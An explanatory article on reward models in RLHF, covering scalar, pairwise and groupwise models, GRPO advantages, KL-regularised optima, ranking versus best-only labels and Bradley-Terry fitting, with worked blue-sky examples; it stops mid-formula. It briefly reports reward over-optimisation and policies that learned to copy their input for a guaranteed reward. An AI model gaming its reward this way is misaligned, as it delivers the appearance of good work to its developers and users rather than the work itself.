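# Reward models that rank whole sets of responses and pairwise preference models in RLHF

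## What does a reward model do in RLHF?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgments about which of its responses are better. RLHF exists because nobody can write a formula that determines whether an explanation is clear or a poem is good, but most people can compare two attempts and say which they prefer. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a core reason the method works is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. RLHF became famous with ChatGPT and is now one of several training stages that follow a model's initial training on internet text.

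Human annotators can't judge every response the model writes during training, so a second model, called the reward model, scores the responses instead. It takes a prompt and a single response and returns one number, which should be higher for responses the annotators would have preferred. This standard form is called a scalar reward model.

Scalar reward models usually learn from records of which of two responses somebody preferred. Once trained, though, they score each response separately, as Xiao and Zhu (2026) point out in *Foundations of Large Language Models*. Sorting the scores of ten responses therefore ranks all ten, even if no annotator ever compared more than two at a time. The dispute is over how good that ranking is and how much of it training needs.

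### The training loop

Take the prompt "Why is the sky blue?" and four responses to it:

- A: "Air scatters blue light far more than red, so blue reaches your eyes from every part of the sky."
- B: "Because of Rayleigh scattering."
- C: "The sky reflects the blue of the ocean."
- D: "Great question! People have wondered about this for ages."

Most people would rank A first. B is correct but explains little, C is confident but false, and D is a harmless non-answer. Two careful annotators could easily disagree about whether C or D is worse.

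RLHF starts with a language model that can already follow instructions. This model is the policy, the reinforcement learning term for what is being trained, and it is treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Developers sample several responses per prompt from the policy or a closely related model. The responses are then judged by people or by an LLM judge, which is a language model prompted or trained to assess responses in place of a human.

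Next, developers train the reward model, which is usually a copy of the same instruction-following model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the last token into a single score. Training pushes the preferred response's score above the rejected one's, most often under the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that one response beats another is a logistic function of the difference in their scores.

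In the last stage, the policy is trained. It writes responses to prompts (called rollouts), the reward model scores each complete response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, which Lambert treats as the canonical recipe, used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for this stage. No annotator has seen the rollouts, so the reward model is always extrapolating from the responses that people did label, and it extrapolates further as the policy changes.

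### The penalty for drifting

A policy trained hard enough against a reward model will produce text that scores well but reads badly. Lambert describes an experiment from Anthropic's 2022 work on RLHF that shows this. The researchers split their preference data in half, fitted one reward model to each half, and trained a policy against the first. After about 150,000 training samples, the policy's scores kept rising on the first reward model but not on the second.

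The usual remedy is to keep a frozen copy of the starting policy, the reference model, and to charge the policy for moving away from it. The objective is then to choose the policy π that maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x) )

Here x is a prompt, y is a response sampled from π, r(x, y) is the reward model's score, and E is the average over prompts and sampled responses. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they are identical. In practice, one estimates it from the sampled responses by subtracting the reference model's log-probability for each response from the policy's. The penalty is large when the policy gives high probability to text that the reference model would almost never produce. The coefficient β sets the weight of this penalty relative to the reward, and a larger β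 keeps the policy closer to where it began.

This objective has an exact solution, which Lambert derives. The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

The odds between any two responses therefore change by a factor of exp(score difference / β). If A scores one point above B, the odds of A over B grow by a factor of about 2.7 when β = 1 and about 22,000 when β = 0.1. In theory, every score gap affects the policy, including gaps between the lowest-scoring responses. But when β is small, nearly all the probability ends up on the top response, so the order of the others has little effect on what the policy writes.

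### From scores to updates

Training approaches that solution in small steps, and at each step the algorithm has to decide whether to make a given rollout more or less likely. It does so by the rollout's advantage: how far its reward lies above or below some baseline. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains an additional model to predict the baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese lab DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath paper, does without the additional model. It samples a group of G responses to the same prompt and compares them with one another:

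A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here r_i is the reward of response i, and the mean and standard deviation are of the group's rewards. When each response has a single score, every token in response i gets the same advantage A_i.

Suppose the reward model gives responses A, B, C and D the scores 3, 2, 0 and −1. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is about 1.58. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of 1.26, 0.63, −0.63 and −1.26, so training makes A and B more likely and C and D less likely. Adding ten to all four scores would leave the advantages unchanged. This suits a reward model fitted to pairs, which learns only differences between scores and has no natural zero.

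Shrinking the scores doesn't change the advantages either. Scores of 0.51, 0.50, 0.48 and 0.47 produce the same four advantages as 3, 2, 0 and −1. A reward model whose scores barely differ therefore moves the policy as strongly as one whose scores are far apart, and if the small differences are noise, the policy trains on that noise at full strength. This case is realistic, since *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of reinforcement learning on writing and roleplay, found that the scores from a fixed scorer fall into a narrower range later in training. If all the scores in a group are equal, the group gives the policy no learning signal. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division by the standard deviation, but Lambert notes that this weakens the signal on hard prompts where only a few of many responses succeed, which may be the prompts most worth learning from.

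Because GRPO compares responses only within their group, errors in their order matter. An error reverses the direction of a response's update if it moves the response across the group mean, and otherwise changes only the update's size. If the scores of A and B in the example are swapped, both stay above the mean, so training still favours two correct answers but pushes harder on the lesser one. If the scores of B and C are swapped, training reinforces C's falsehood about the ocean and suppresses B's correct answer. *GRRM* (2026), a paper on reward models for machine translation, claims that any inversion in the ranking produces gradients that mislead training, which is true in a sense but doesn't distinguish between errors of very different size.

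A reward model is also useful without any policy training. Best-of-N sampling draws N responses to a prompt, scores them with the reward model, and keeps the one with the highest score. (Fine-tuning the policy on responses kept this way is a separate method, called rejection sampling.) With the four responses above, best-of-4 returns A, and the exact scores of B, C and D have no effect as long as they are lower than A's.

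How much a reward model improves on picking a response at random depends on the reward model and the test. In *PaTaRM*, Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025) drew eight responses per prompt from the small model Qwen3-4B. On IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check, picking with an 8-billion-parameter scalar reward model instead of at random raised prompt-level accuracy from 66.5% to 76.5%. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often a response beats a rival model's, the same reward model raised the win rate only from 14.2% to 14.7%. Their own reward model, of the same size and trained on the same data, raised it to 20.0%.

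### Labels, inputs and outputs

The word "pairwise" causes much of the confusion in this field because it can describe any of three separate choices, which are what annotators label, what a model takes as input, and what it outputs.

Training a reward model starts with labels on responses. Suppose a prompt has four responses, A, B, C and D. A best-only label that identifies A implies that A beats B, C and D, but leaves the other three pairs unranked. A pair label covers one comparison, such as B over C. A full ranking, such as A over B over C over D, gives the order of all six pairs. Annotators can also rate each response separately, say from one to five, which gives an order that can include ties, although Xiao and Zhu warn that different raters often give inconsistent scores to similar responses. Detailed labels are easy to convert into less detailed ones, and developers often do so. With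 the widely used UltraFeedback dataset, for example, they commonly pair the highest-rated response to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one.

The second choice is how many responses the model reads at once, and the third is whether it returns a score, a winner or an order. The main types of model combine the three like this:

| Model | Usual labels | Reads at once | Returns | Result for A, B, C, D |
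|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | Pairs | One response | A score | Four numbers to sort |
| Pairwise preference model | Pairs | Two responses | A winner, or a probability of winning | Up to six verdicts to combine |
| Groupwise ranker | Rankings, often assembled from other signals | Several responses | An order | One ranking |

A typical pairwise preference model is an LLM judge with the prompt from MT-Bench, a chat evaluation. The judge reads a question and two answers, writes a short explanation, and then chooses the first answer, the second, or a tie. The prompt includes an instruction to ignore the order and length of the answers, because both are known to sway verdicts. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) notes that repeating the comparison over many pairs can produce a ranking. However, the separate verdicts may not fit into a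 single order. GRPO also requires numerical rewards, and Jian and colleagues say that converting wins into rewards introduces approximation error and makes training less stable.

The Ranking Reward Model in *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) is a groupwise ranker that reads a list of responses together and predicts their order directly. *From Absolute to Relative* argues that this shared context makes the order more reliable than one obtained by sorting separate scores. In the training orders, correct responses always rank above incorrect ones, and the order among responses with the same correctness comes mainly from a scalar reward model's scores. A stronger language model is used where those scores put a wrong answer above a right one. The groupwise ranker therefore learns to order responses with the same correctness largely from the kind of model it is meant to improve on.

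A ranking can also be converted back into scores. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026), which trains models to reason about images, uses a judge to sort all the responses that pass a correctness check into tiers. Each response's score is the fraction of the other responses it beats, with a tie counting as half a win. If the judge puts A on top, B and C together in the middle and D at the bottom, the scores are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The method subtracts the group's mean from each score and uses the result as an additional reward.

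The choice of labels does not determine the other two choices. *PaTaRM* uses pairs as labels, but its model reads one response at a time, writes an assessment of it and ends with a score. During training, the model assesses each response in a pair several times. An assessment of the preferred response earns a reward only if its score is above the rejected response's average score, and an assessment of the rejected response earns one only if its score is below the preferred response's average. Authors can correctly call this model pairwise, based on its labels, or pointwise (the common term for scoring one response at a time), based on its inputs.

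The evidence so far is mixed on whether scoring responses one at a time orders them well enough. *RRC* (2026) reports that a generative reward model, which writes out its reasoning before giving a label, puts nearly all its probability on one label when it scores responses one at a time. Responses of similar quality then get almost the same score. But that model's score is the probability of a particular word, so the finding may not hold for a scalar reward model, which has its own output layer.

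*RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how reward models handle diverse preferences, reports more favorable results for scalar models. Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar model with 8 billion parameters, ordered 70.0% of pairs correctly, compared with 69.8% for the much larger Qwen3-235B, which was prompted to rank the whole list. When the benchmark reworded the prompts, the scalar model's consistency was 58% and the list-ranking model's was 16%. However, the scalar model picked the best response from the full set only 49% of the time. A model can order most pairs correctly and still rank the wrong response first, which matters for best-of-N because it uses only the top-ranked response.

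## Why might it not be enough to know which response is best?

Best-of-N sampling needs only the best response in a set. As Sriraman and Block note in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026), multiplying all the scores by a positive constant doesn't change the choice. But the reward model has to find the best response in whatever set comes up. A model that could do this for every possible set could in effect rank all the responses, since one could repeatedly remove the best response and have the model pick the best of the rest. A label that marks only the best response in one set gives much less information than a full ranking.

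Training a policy with an algorithm such as GRPO requires a reward for every response in the group. A label that identifies only the best response doesn't distinguish between the others, so they all get the same reward, usually zero.

### What happens to the second-best response

Take the four answers about the blue sky again, and suppose an ideal judge would give A (the clear explanation) a reward of 0.9, B (the bare mention of Rayleigh scattering) 0.7, C (the ocean) 0.4 and D (the non-answer) 0.1. Call these the true rewards. If the four answers form one GRPO group, their advantages depend on what the developers know:

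| Rewards used | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards: 0.9, 0.7, 0.4, 0.1 | 1.24 | 0.58 | −0.41 | −1.40 |
| Best-only: 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Full ranking: 3, 2, 1, 0 | 1.34 | 0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |

The best-only rewards have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433, so A gets a normalized reward of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73 and each of the others gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Training therefore pushes down B, a correct answer, as hard as it pushes down D. With the full ranking, B's reward is above the mean, so training pushes B up.

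In a group of G responses, a best-only label always gives the winner an advantage of √(G − 1) and every other response −1/√(G − 1), regardless of their quality. Four nearly identical answers get the same advantages as the four above, and so do four terrible ones, in which case training strongly reinforces the least terrible. *TSPO* (2026), a study of models that answer questions by searching repeatedly, points out a related flaw in right-or-wrong rewards, which give near misses the same zero as complete failures. At least 40% of the groups in its training runs contained only wrong answers and so gave no signal.

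We can calculate how much smaller the gain is with the best-only label by assuming that the four answers are the only possible ones, each with a probability of 25%, and that one small training step shifts their log-probabilities in proportion to their advantages. The gain in average true reward is then proportional to the correlation between the rewards used and the true rewards. That correlation is 0.71 for the best-only label and 0.996 for the ranking, so a step achieves 71% of the possible gain with the best-only label and nearly all of it with the ranking.

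A response faces different rivals in different groups. If it is better than a fraction q of the policy's output, it beats all three rivals in a random group of four with probability q³, so its best-only reward averages q³ over many groups. For q = 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, the average advantages are 1.11, 0.21, −0.43 and −0.58. A response better than 70% of the policy's output fails to come first in about two groups in three, but training still reinforces it on average. *Compute Aligned Training* (Ousherovitch and Tewari, 2026) derives nearly the same quantity, N·q^(N−1), as the weight a response should get if users will see the best of N samples.

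Labels that identify only the best response recover the order of the responses in the long run, but the process is noisy, and many individual updates point the wrong way. These labels also barely separate bad responses from very bad ones. Because a language model rarely writes the same long response twice, the noise has to average out across similar responses, and it is uncertain how well this works.

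Another option is to reinforce the better responses without penalising the worse ones. *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (YSS, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested a variant of GRPO that updates only on responses with positive advantages. It matched or beat GRPO on maths and question answering with three models of three to four billion parameters. The gains were clearest where models trained with the standard algorithms collapsed into random or repetitive text. The paper's explanation is that lowering the probability of one token raises the probability of others, which may be no better. This is decent evidence that the order among the worse responses matters less than GRPO's formula implies, at least on tasks with checkable answers. However, the method only partly makes up for the missing information in best-only labels, because it would reinforce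 both A and B with the true rewards but only A with a best-only label.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

One can also compare the labels at the end of training, using the exact optimum of the KL-regularised objective. To derive it for a single prompt, write the objective as a sum over responses:

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

The probabilities π(y) must add up to one. The derivation in *EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalising a model's output, handles that constraint with a Lagrange multiplier λ. Differentiating with respect to π(y) and setting the result to zero gives

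r(y) − β( log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) + 1 ) + λ = 0

Since β and λ are the same for every response, r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) must be as well. If it were higher for A than for B, moving a little probability from B to A would improve the objective. Solving for π(y) gives the optimum already stated, π_ref(y) · exp( r(y) / β ) divided by the sum of that expression over all responses. The objective is strictly concave, so there is no other maximum.

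Now suppose that the reference model gives each of the four answers a probability of 25%. With the true rewards and β = 0.25, the exponentials are e^3.6 = 36.6 for A, e^2.8 = 16.4 for B, e^1.6 = 4.95 for C and e^0.4 = 1.49 for D. Dividing each by their total of 59.5 gives the policy. With best-only rewards and β = 0.5, they are e^2 = 7.39 for A and 1 for each of the others. (*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) runs the same calculation on 8,192 sampled responses per prompt, as an idealised stand-in for reinforcement learning.)

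| Policy | A | B | C | D | Average true reward | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.525 | 0 |
| True rewards, β = 0.25 | 61.5% | 27.6% | 8.3% | 2.5% | 0.783 | 0.43 |
| Ranking (1, ⅔, ⅓, 0), β = ⅓ | 64.4% | 23.7% | 8.7% | 3.2% | 0.783 | 0.44 |
| Best-only (1, 0, 0, 0), β = 0.5 | 71.1% | 9.6% | 9.6% | 9.6% | 0.756 | 0.47 |

The values of β differ because the effect of a given β depends on the spread of the rewards. KL is a fairer basis for comparison, and by that measure the best-only policy has moved further from the reference and gained less. It produces A more often than the other policies do, but it can't shift probability from D to B.

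Adjusting β so that every policy has a KL of 0.43 gives an average reward of 0.783 with the true rewards, 0.782 with the ranking and 0.747 with the best-only label. The policy based on the true rewards has the highest average reward at its KL by construction. The best-only label achieves 86% of the possible improvement over the reference, and the ranking achieves more than 99%. The ranking does this well partly because the gaps between the true rewards (0.2, 0.3 and 0.3) happen to be almost even.

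The best-only label does better the harder one trains. At a KL of 0.98, the true rewards give 0.873 and the best-only label gives 0.855. As β approaches zero, a limit described in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), every version writes only A. A best-only label is therefore enough for a policy that fully optimizes the reward, but the KL penalty is there to prevent that.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove a general version of this. They ask which changes to a reward function leave a given outcome unchanged, since nobody needs to collect information that doesn't affect the outcome. Their results cover tasks with many steps, but are simpler when a whole response counts as one action. In that case, the set of optimal policies stays the same under any change that keeps the same responses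 ranked highest. If the objective includes an entropy term, which is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference, the optimal policy stays the same only when the change adds an equal amount to the reward of every response to a given prompt.

They also remark that reinforcement learning often fails to find the global optimum, so "it may be prudent to preserve the entire policy order" and not just the best policies. They say this while discussing future work and don't prove it. It still seems right for RLHF, where training stops early on purpose as well as through failure to find the optimum.

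### When users see the best of several samples

So far the goal has been a high average reward for a single response, but sometimes that is the wrong goal. If a program can test code automatically, a developer may sample many attempts and keep the best, so nine bad attempts do no harm if the tenth is excellent.

In *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, Tang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) work out what training should do in that case. They credit each response with how much the group's highest reward would fall without it. Removing A from the example lowers the maximum from 0.9 to 0.7, so A gets 0.2, while B, C and D get zero because removing any one of them leaves the maximum unchanged. The order of B, C and D doesn't matter here, but the calculation still needs A's lead over the runner-up, which a label that only identifies the best response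 doesn't provide. The training signal is also sparse and noisy, since only one response per group contributes. On a dataset of maths problems, their 8-billion-parameter model did slightly better than one trained the ordinary way when given four attempts.

A less extreme approach comes from Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*. For rewards between 0 and 1, average reward equals the probability of exceeding a threshold τ, summed over all thresholds from 0 to 1. Their method, TailRL, sums the logarithm of that probability instead:

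∫₀¹ log P( r > τ ) dτ

Because the objective uses the logarithm of the chance of clearing a threshold, raising that chance from 1% to 2% counts as much as raising it from 50% to 100%, so rare high rewards get more weight. The objective's gradient is provably the sum of the gradients for best-of-1, best-of-2, best-of-3 and so on, with best-of-k weighted by 1/k. Developers therefore don't have to decide in advance how many samples users will draw.

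The responses that exceed a threshold share its one unit of credit equally. All four responses exceed every threshold up to 0.1, so each gets 0.1 / 4 = 0.025. A, B and C share the credit from 0.1 to 0.4 and get another 0.1 each. A and B share the credit from 0.4 to 0.7 and get another 0.15 each, and A alone gets the last 0.2. The totals are 0.475, 0.275, 0.125 and 0.025. Subtracting their mean of 0.225 gives advantages of +0.25, +0.05, −0.10 and −0.20.

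A's advantage is now five times B's, compared with about twice B's when GRPO uses the true rewards. B's advantage is still positive, and C's is still higher than D's. TailRL gives more weight to the top of the order, but it also uses the rest of the order and the gaps between rewards.

TailRL performs well when excellent responses are rare. In one experiment, a small model rewrote slow C++ programs for a reward equal to the speed-up, or zero if the new program was wrong. GRPO and RLOO, a similar method, learned to copy the input, which guarantees a reward of 1. TailRL reached an average reward of 2.92, and the best of 1,024 samples ran 7.7 times faster on average than the original program, but fewer of its individual rewrites were correct. In a maze task, TailRL's advantage over GRPO and RLOO mostly disappeared when the starting policy already found the shortest path fairly often.

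Ousherovitch and Tewari found the same trade-off between one attempt and many when they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on maths with an objective designed for 64 attempts. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the share of problems the model solved at least once in 64 attempts rose from 59.8% to 67.6%, but the share it solved on a single attempt fell from 15.8% to 13.5%. According to *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (2026), learning to maximise the best of k samples is, in general, k times more demanding than ordinary reinforcement learning.

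This may not carry over well to learned reward models. The TailRL experiments used rewards that a program can compute exactly, such as running time or path length. A learned reward model makes mistakes, and the response it scores highest is more likely than most to be overrated. Sriraman and Block describe this happening in best-of-N when N is large. Putting extra weight on the highest-scoring responses would amplify these mistakes.

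Sometimes the bottom of the ranking matters most. *InfAlign* (2024) looked for the best way to transform rewards before training, given how developers will use the samples. A steep exponential that stretches the top of the scale is close to ideal if they keep the best of four samples, but a different transformation works best if they care about the worst of four. A label that identifies only the best answer would give little help to a developer who worries mainly about rare terrible answers.

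### What an order leaves out

Even a perfect ranking of responses isn't always enough to determine which of two policies is better. Compare a policy that always writes C with one that writes A half the time and D half the time. Their average true rewards are 0.4 and 0.5, so the mixed policy is better. If C's reward were 0.6 instead, the four responses would be in the same order, but the policy that always writes C would be better. Preserving the order of policies, as Skalse and colleagues want to do, therefore requires more than preserving the order of responses.

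Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the exact condition for two reward functions to put all policies in the same order. For single responses to prompts, the second function must equal the first multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant that may differ between prompts. The gaps between rewards must therefore have the same relative sizes under both functions, both within a prompt and between prompts.

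The more serious omission is probably how much a better response matters on one prompt compared with another. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) give the example of two models tested on three prompts. One model wins two of them through small improvements worth 0.2 each, and the other wins the third by avoiding a dangerous medical error, worth 100. Counting wins favours the wrong model. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only which response is better can always find the best available model, because the data don't show how to trade one prompt against another.

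Their remedy is to ask annotators how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. Five annotators gave more than 25,000 such judgments and reported that each took 6–10% longer than an ordinary comparison. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56% less error than a model trained on comparisons alone. The test favours the first model, because it was trained on the kind of label it had to predict, but the result shows that the amounts are more than noise. Standard GRPO would discard part of this information because its advantages don't depend on the overall size of the gaps between rewards in a group.

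## How do pairwise comparisons yield an order over all responses?

A single comparison orders only two responses. Ordering a whole set takes an assumption that connects the comparisons, and the usual one is that each response has a fixed strength, whichever rival it faces. The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns strengths into probabilities. If responses A and B have strengths p_A and p_B, both above zero, then

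P(A over B) = p_A / (p_A + p_B)

A response four times as strong as its rival therefore wins four comparisons in five. Reward models use the logarithm of the strength, r = log p, because it can take any value, positive or negative. As Lambert shows, substituting p = exp(r) and dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r_A) gives

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here σ is the logistic function, with σ(0) = 0.5, σ(1) ≈ 0.73 and σ(3) ≈ 0.95. The gap between two scores therefore equals the logarithm of the odds that the first response wins.

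Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give one set of assumptions that produces the Bradley-Terry formula. Each response has a true reward, and each annotator adds a personal bias for or against it, so an annotator may prefer the response with the lower true reward. An annotator always gives the same verdict on the same pair, so the randomness comes from which annotator sees it. If the biases follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a long right tail), the difference between two biases follows a logistic distribution, and the formula holds exactly. Normally distributed biases lead to a similar model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. Both versions assume that the biases are equally spread out for every prompt, which is doubtful, since people surely disagree more about poems than about arithmetic.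 The formula also doesn't allow ties, and according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), it gives a response the same reward whatever the alternatives were.

### Fitting the scores

Nobody observes the scores, so developers choose the ones that make the annotators' labels most probable. This is maximum-likelihood estimation. For one label, in which response w won and response l lost, it means minimising the loss

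−log σ(r_w − r_l)

and the full loss is the average over all labels. Differentiating shows what one label does. The loss falls at a rate of 1 − σ(r_w − r_l) as the winner's score rises, and at the same rate as the loser's score falls. That rate is the probability the model had given to the wrong result. It is 0.5 if the two scores are equal, 0.12 if the winner is already two points ahead and 0.88 if it is two points behind. Training therefore pushes the two scores apart, and pushes hardest on pairs that are in the wrong order.

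A neural network can't change one response's score without affecting the other's, because both responses pass through the same weights. If the network represents the two responses in nearly the same way, the weight changes that raise one score and lower the other almost cancel. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows that the size of an update depends on the distance between the two representations as well as on the prediction error. For example, a correct program and a copy with one fatal bug produce a small update even when the network prefers the buggy one.

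To fix this, they divide each pair's loss by that distance, measured against a running average. They trained reward models on 80,000 pairs, starting from the small language model Gemma 2B. The change raised accuracy on the reasoning pairs of RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from 75.4% to 80.7%. Average accuracy over all four categories rose only from 72.3% to 73.6%. The problem probably matters more for ranking groups than that average suggests, because responses that one policy samples for the same prompt often differ in these small ways.

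Some annotators also record how strongly they prefer the winner. Meta used this information for Llama 2 by subtracting a margin from r_w − r_l inside the loss, so a clear preference requires a wider gap. Lambert reports that Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing benefits. In tests by Xie and colleagues, adding the margin lowered average accuracy by about one point.

### From two comparisons to a third

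Suppose annotators compare the explanation of the blue sky (A) with the bare mention of Rayleigh scattering (B) ten times, and A wins eight. They also compare B with the false claim about the ocean (C) ten times, and B wins seven. Nobody compares A with C.

If d is the gap between A and B, the log-likelihood of the first ten labels is

8 log σ(d) + 2 log( 1 − σ(d) )

Its slope is 8 − 10σ(d), which is zero when σ(d) = 0.8. The best gap is therefore log(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39, and the same calculation for B and C gives log(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85. Before rounding, the two gaps add up to 2.23, so the predicted chance that A beats C is σ(2.23), or about 0.90. Multiplying the odds gives the same answer more directly, since 4 to 1 times 7 to 3 is about 9.3 to 1.

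The 0.90 comes from the model's assumption and could easily be wrong. Suppose that annotators now compare A with C ten times and A wins only six. There are three results to explain but only two gaps to adjust, so the fit has to compromise:

| Pair | Observed wins | Predicted before A met C | Best fit to all 30 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 80% | 80% | 67% |
| B over C | 70% | 70% | 57% |
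| A over C | 60% | 90% | 73% |

The order is still A, B, C, but all three fitted probabilities are now far from the observed win rates. However, the predicted total wins for each response are correct. For example, A won 14 of its 20 comparisons, and the fitted probabilities predict 6.7 wins against B and 7.3 against C, which add up to 14. If C had won most of its comparisons with A, the results would have formed a cycle, which no set of scores can reproduce.

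### What the comparisons leave open

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding a constant c to every score changes nothing, because (r_A + c) − (r_B + c) = r_A − r_B. The scores 2.23, 0.85 and 0 fit the first 20 labels exactly as well as 102.23, 100.85 and 100. Statisticians choose the constant by convention, such as by making the scores add up to zero.

Annotators normally compare responses to the same prompt, so the rewards for each prompt are determined only up to an added constant. Their labels can show which answer about the sky is best, but not whether it is better than the worst answer to a different question. This doesn't matter for best-of-N or GRPO, which only compare responses to the same prompt.

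The comparisons also have to connect the responses. If annotators only compare A with B and C with D, adding five points to the scores of both A and B doesn't change the fit, so the data don't determine whether A is better than C. Connected comparisons may still not be enough. If A beats B ten times out of ten, a wider gap between their scores always fits better, so no finite gap is best. Butler's *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* describes such cases, in which the estimated probability of a win reaches 0 or 1.

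Once a convention fixes the constant, the labels determine a single best set of scores if and only if a chain of wins leads from every response to every other. The mathematician Lester Ford proved this in 1957, and *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) restates the theorem. The first 20 labels above meet the condition because the weaker responses sometimes won. A beat B and B beat C, but C also beat B and B also beat A. Some disagreement among annotators is therefore useful, because without it the labels would give an order but not the gaps between scores.

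### Elo ratings and the Borda count

Elo ratings, best known from chess, fit the same model one game at a time. After a game between A and B, A's rating changes by

K · (S − E)

where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, E is the win probability that the current ratings predict, and K sets the size of the step. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. For a win, S − E is the 1 − σ term from the loss above, so Elo is stochastic gradient descent on the Bradley-Terry likelihood with a fixed step size, as *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* (2024) points out. Only the units differ: a gap of 1 in r is about 174 chess points, so A's predicted lead over C is 388 points. A reward model's training step follows the same rule, except that it adjusts the weights of a network instead of two ratings.

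Elo never goes back over old games, so the order of games affects the ratings. If two players start level with K = 32 and each wins once, the one who won the second game ends up about three points ahead. Fitting both games together would leave them equal. *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning* (2025) proves that Elo's predicted win rates are still right on average for any player who appears often enough, even if an adversary picks the results, but this guarantee doesn't cover individual match-ups. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) cites a study in which the Bradley-Terry model was a poor fit for matches between about 200 chess programs.

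The Borda count scores each response by its average share of wins against the others, and it needs no model of probabilities. With the probabilities predicted from the first 20 labels, A scores (0.80 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.85, B scores 0.45 and C scores 0.20. The tier scores in *Prioritizing the Best* are also Borda counts, because they are the fraction of other responses that a response beats.

When annotators compare every pair equally often, the Borda count and the Bradley-Terry model give the same order, because the fitted scores must reproduce each response's total wins and a higher score always predicts more wins. The two can disagree when responses face different opponents. Suppose a new answer, E, meets only C and wins nine times out of ten. E's 90% win rate is higher than A's 80% against B, but C is a weaker opponent than B. The Bradley-Terry model accounts for this and puts E 2.20 points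 above C, just behind A, which is 2.23 above C.

### When each response is compared only once

Preference datasets for RLHF contain far too few comparisons to estimate a score for each response this way. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025, conference version) contrasts them with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two language models. Chatbot Arena had 1.7 million votes on 130 models, or more than 26,000 per model. In a typical preference dataset, each response appears in only one comparison, so N responses give N/2 comparisons. Estimating N scores from random comparisons takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons, and the best known method needs on the order of N (log N)³. For 80,000 responses, N log N is about 900,000, ignoring constant factors, but the dataset would have only 40,000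 comparisons.

The comparisons form 40,000 separate pairs, and each response has either won or lost its only comparison. Classical estimation would make the gap within every pair infinite and leave the order between pairs undetermined.

A reward model computes a response's score from its features instead of treating each response as a separate player. Sports analysts similarly predict the strength of a team new to the league from features such as its budget. Statisticians extended the Bradley-Terry model in this way in the 1970s, by making the score a function of measured features. In a reward model, the features are an embedding, the list of numbers by which a language model represents a text.

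Consider a toy example with two features, correctness and explanation. Suppose that, on many other prompts, correct answers beat incorrect ones 88% of the time when both include an explanation, and answers with an explanation beat those without one 73% of the time when both are correct. Since σ(2) = 0.88 and σ(1) = 0.73, correctness adds two points to an answer's score and an explanation adds one. For the blue-sky prompt, A is correct and includes an explanation, B is only correct, C includes an explanation but is incorrect, and D is neither correct nor explained. Their scores are 3, 2, 1 and 0, which puts all four in order even though annotators compared no responses to this prompt.

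The quality of the order therefore depends on the features the network uses to score responses. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* notes that reward models tend to overrate long responses, because a longer text is more likely to contain what the annotator wanted. A network that has learned to favour length will do so for every response it scores. A large network could also memorise the 40,000 separate results without learning anything general. Lambert says that developers usually train reward models for only one pass over the data to avoid such overfitting.

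Sun and colleagues prove that this kind of generalisation can work. They assume the true reward is a smooth function of a known embedding, few comparisons are nearly certain in advance, and training comes close to the best possible fit for a network of suitable size. The predicted win probabilities and score gaps then approach their true values as the number of labels n grows.

The theorem is reassuring in principle, but it gives little comfort about real datasets. In the most favourable case it covers, the bound on the error shrinks roughly in proportion to

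n^( −2s / (2s + d) )

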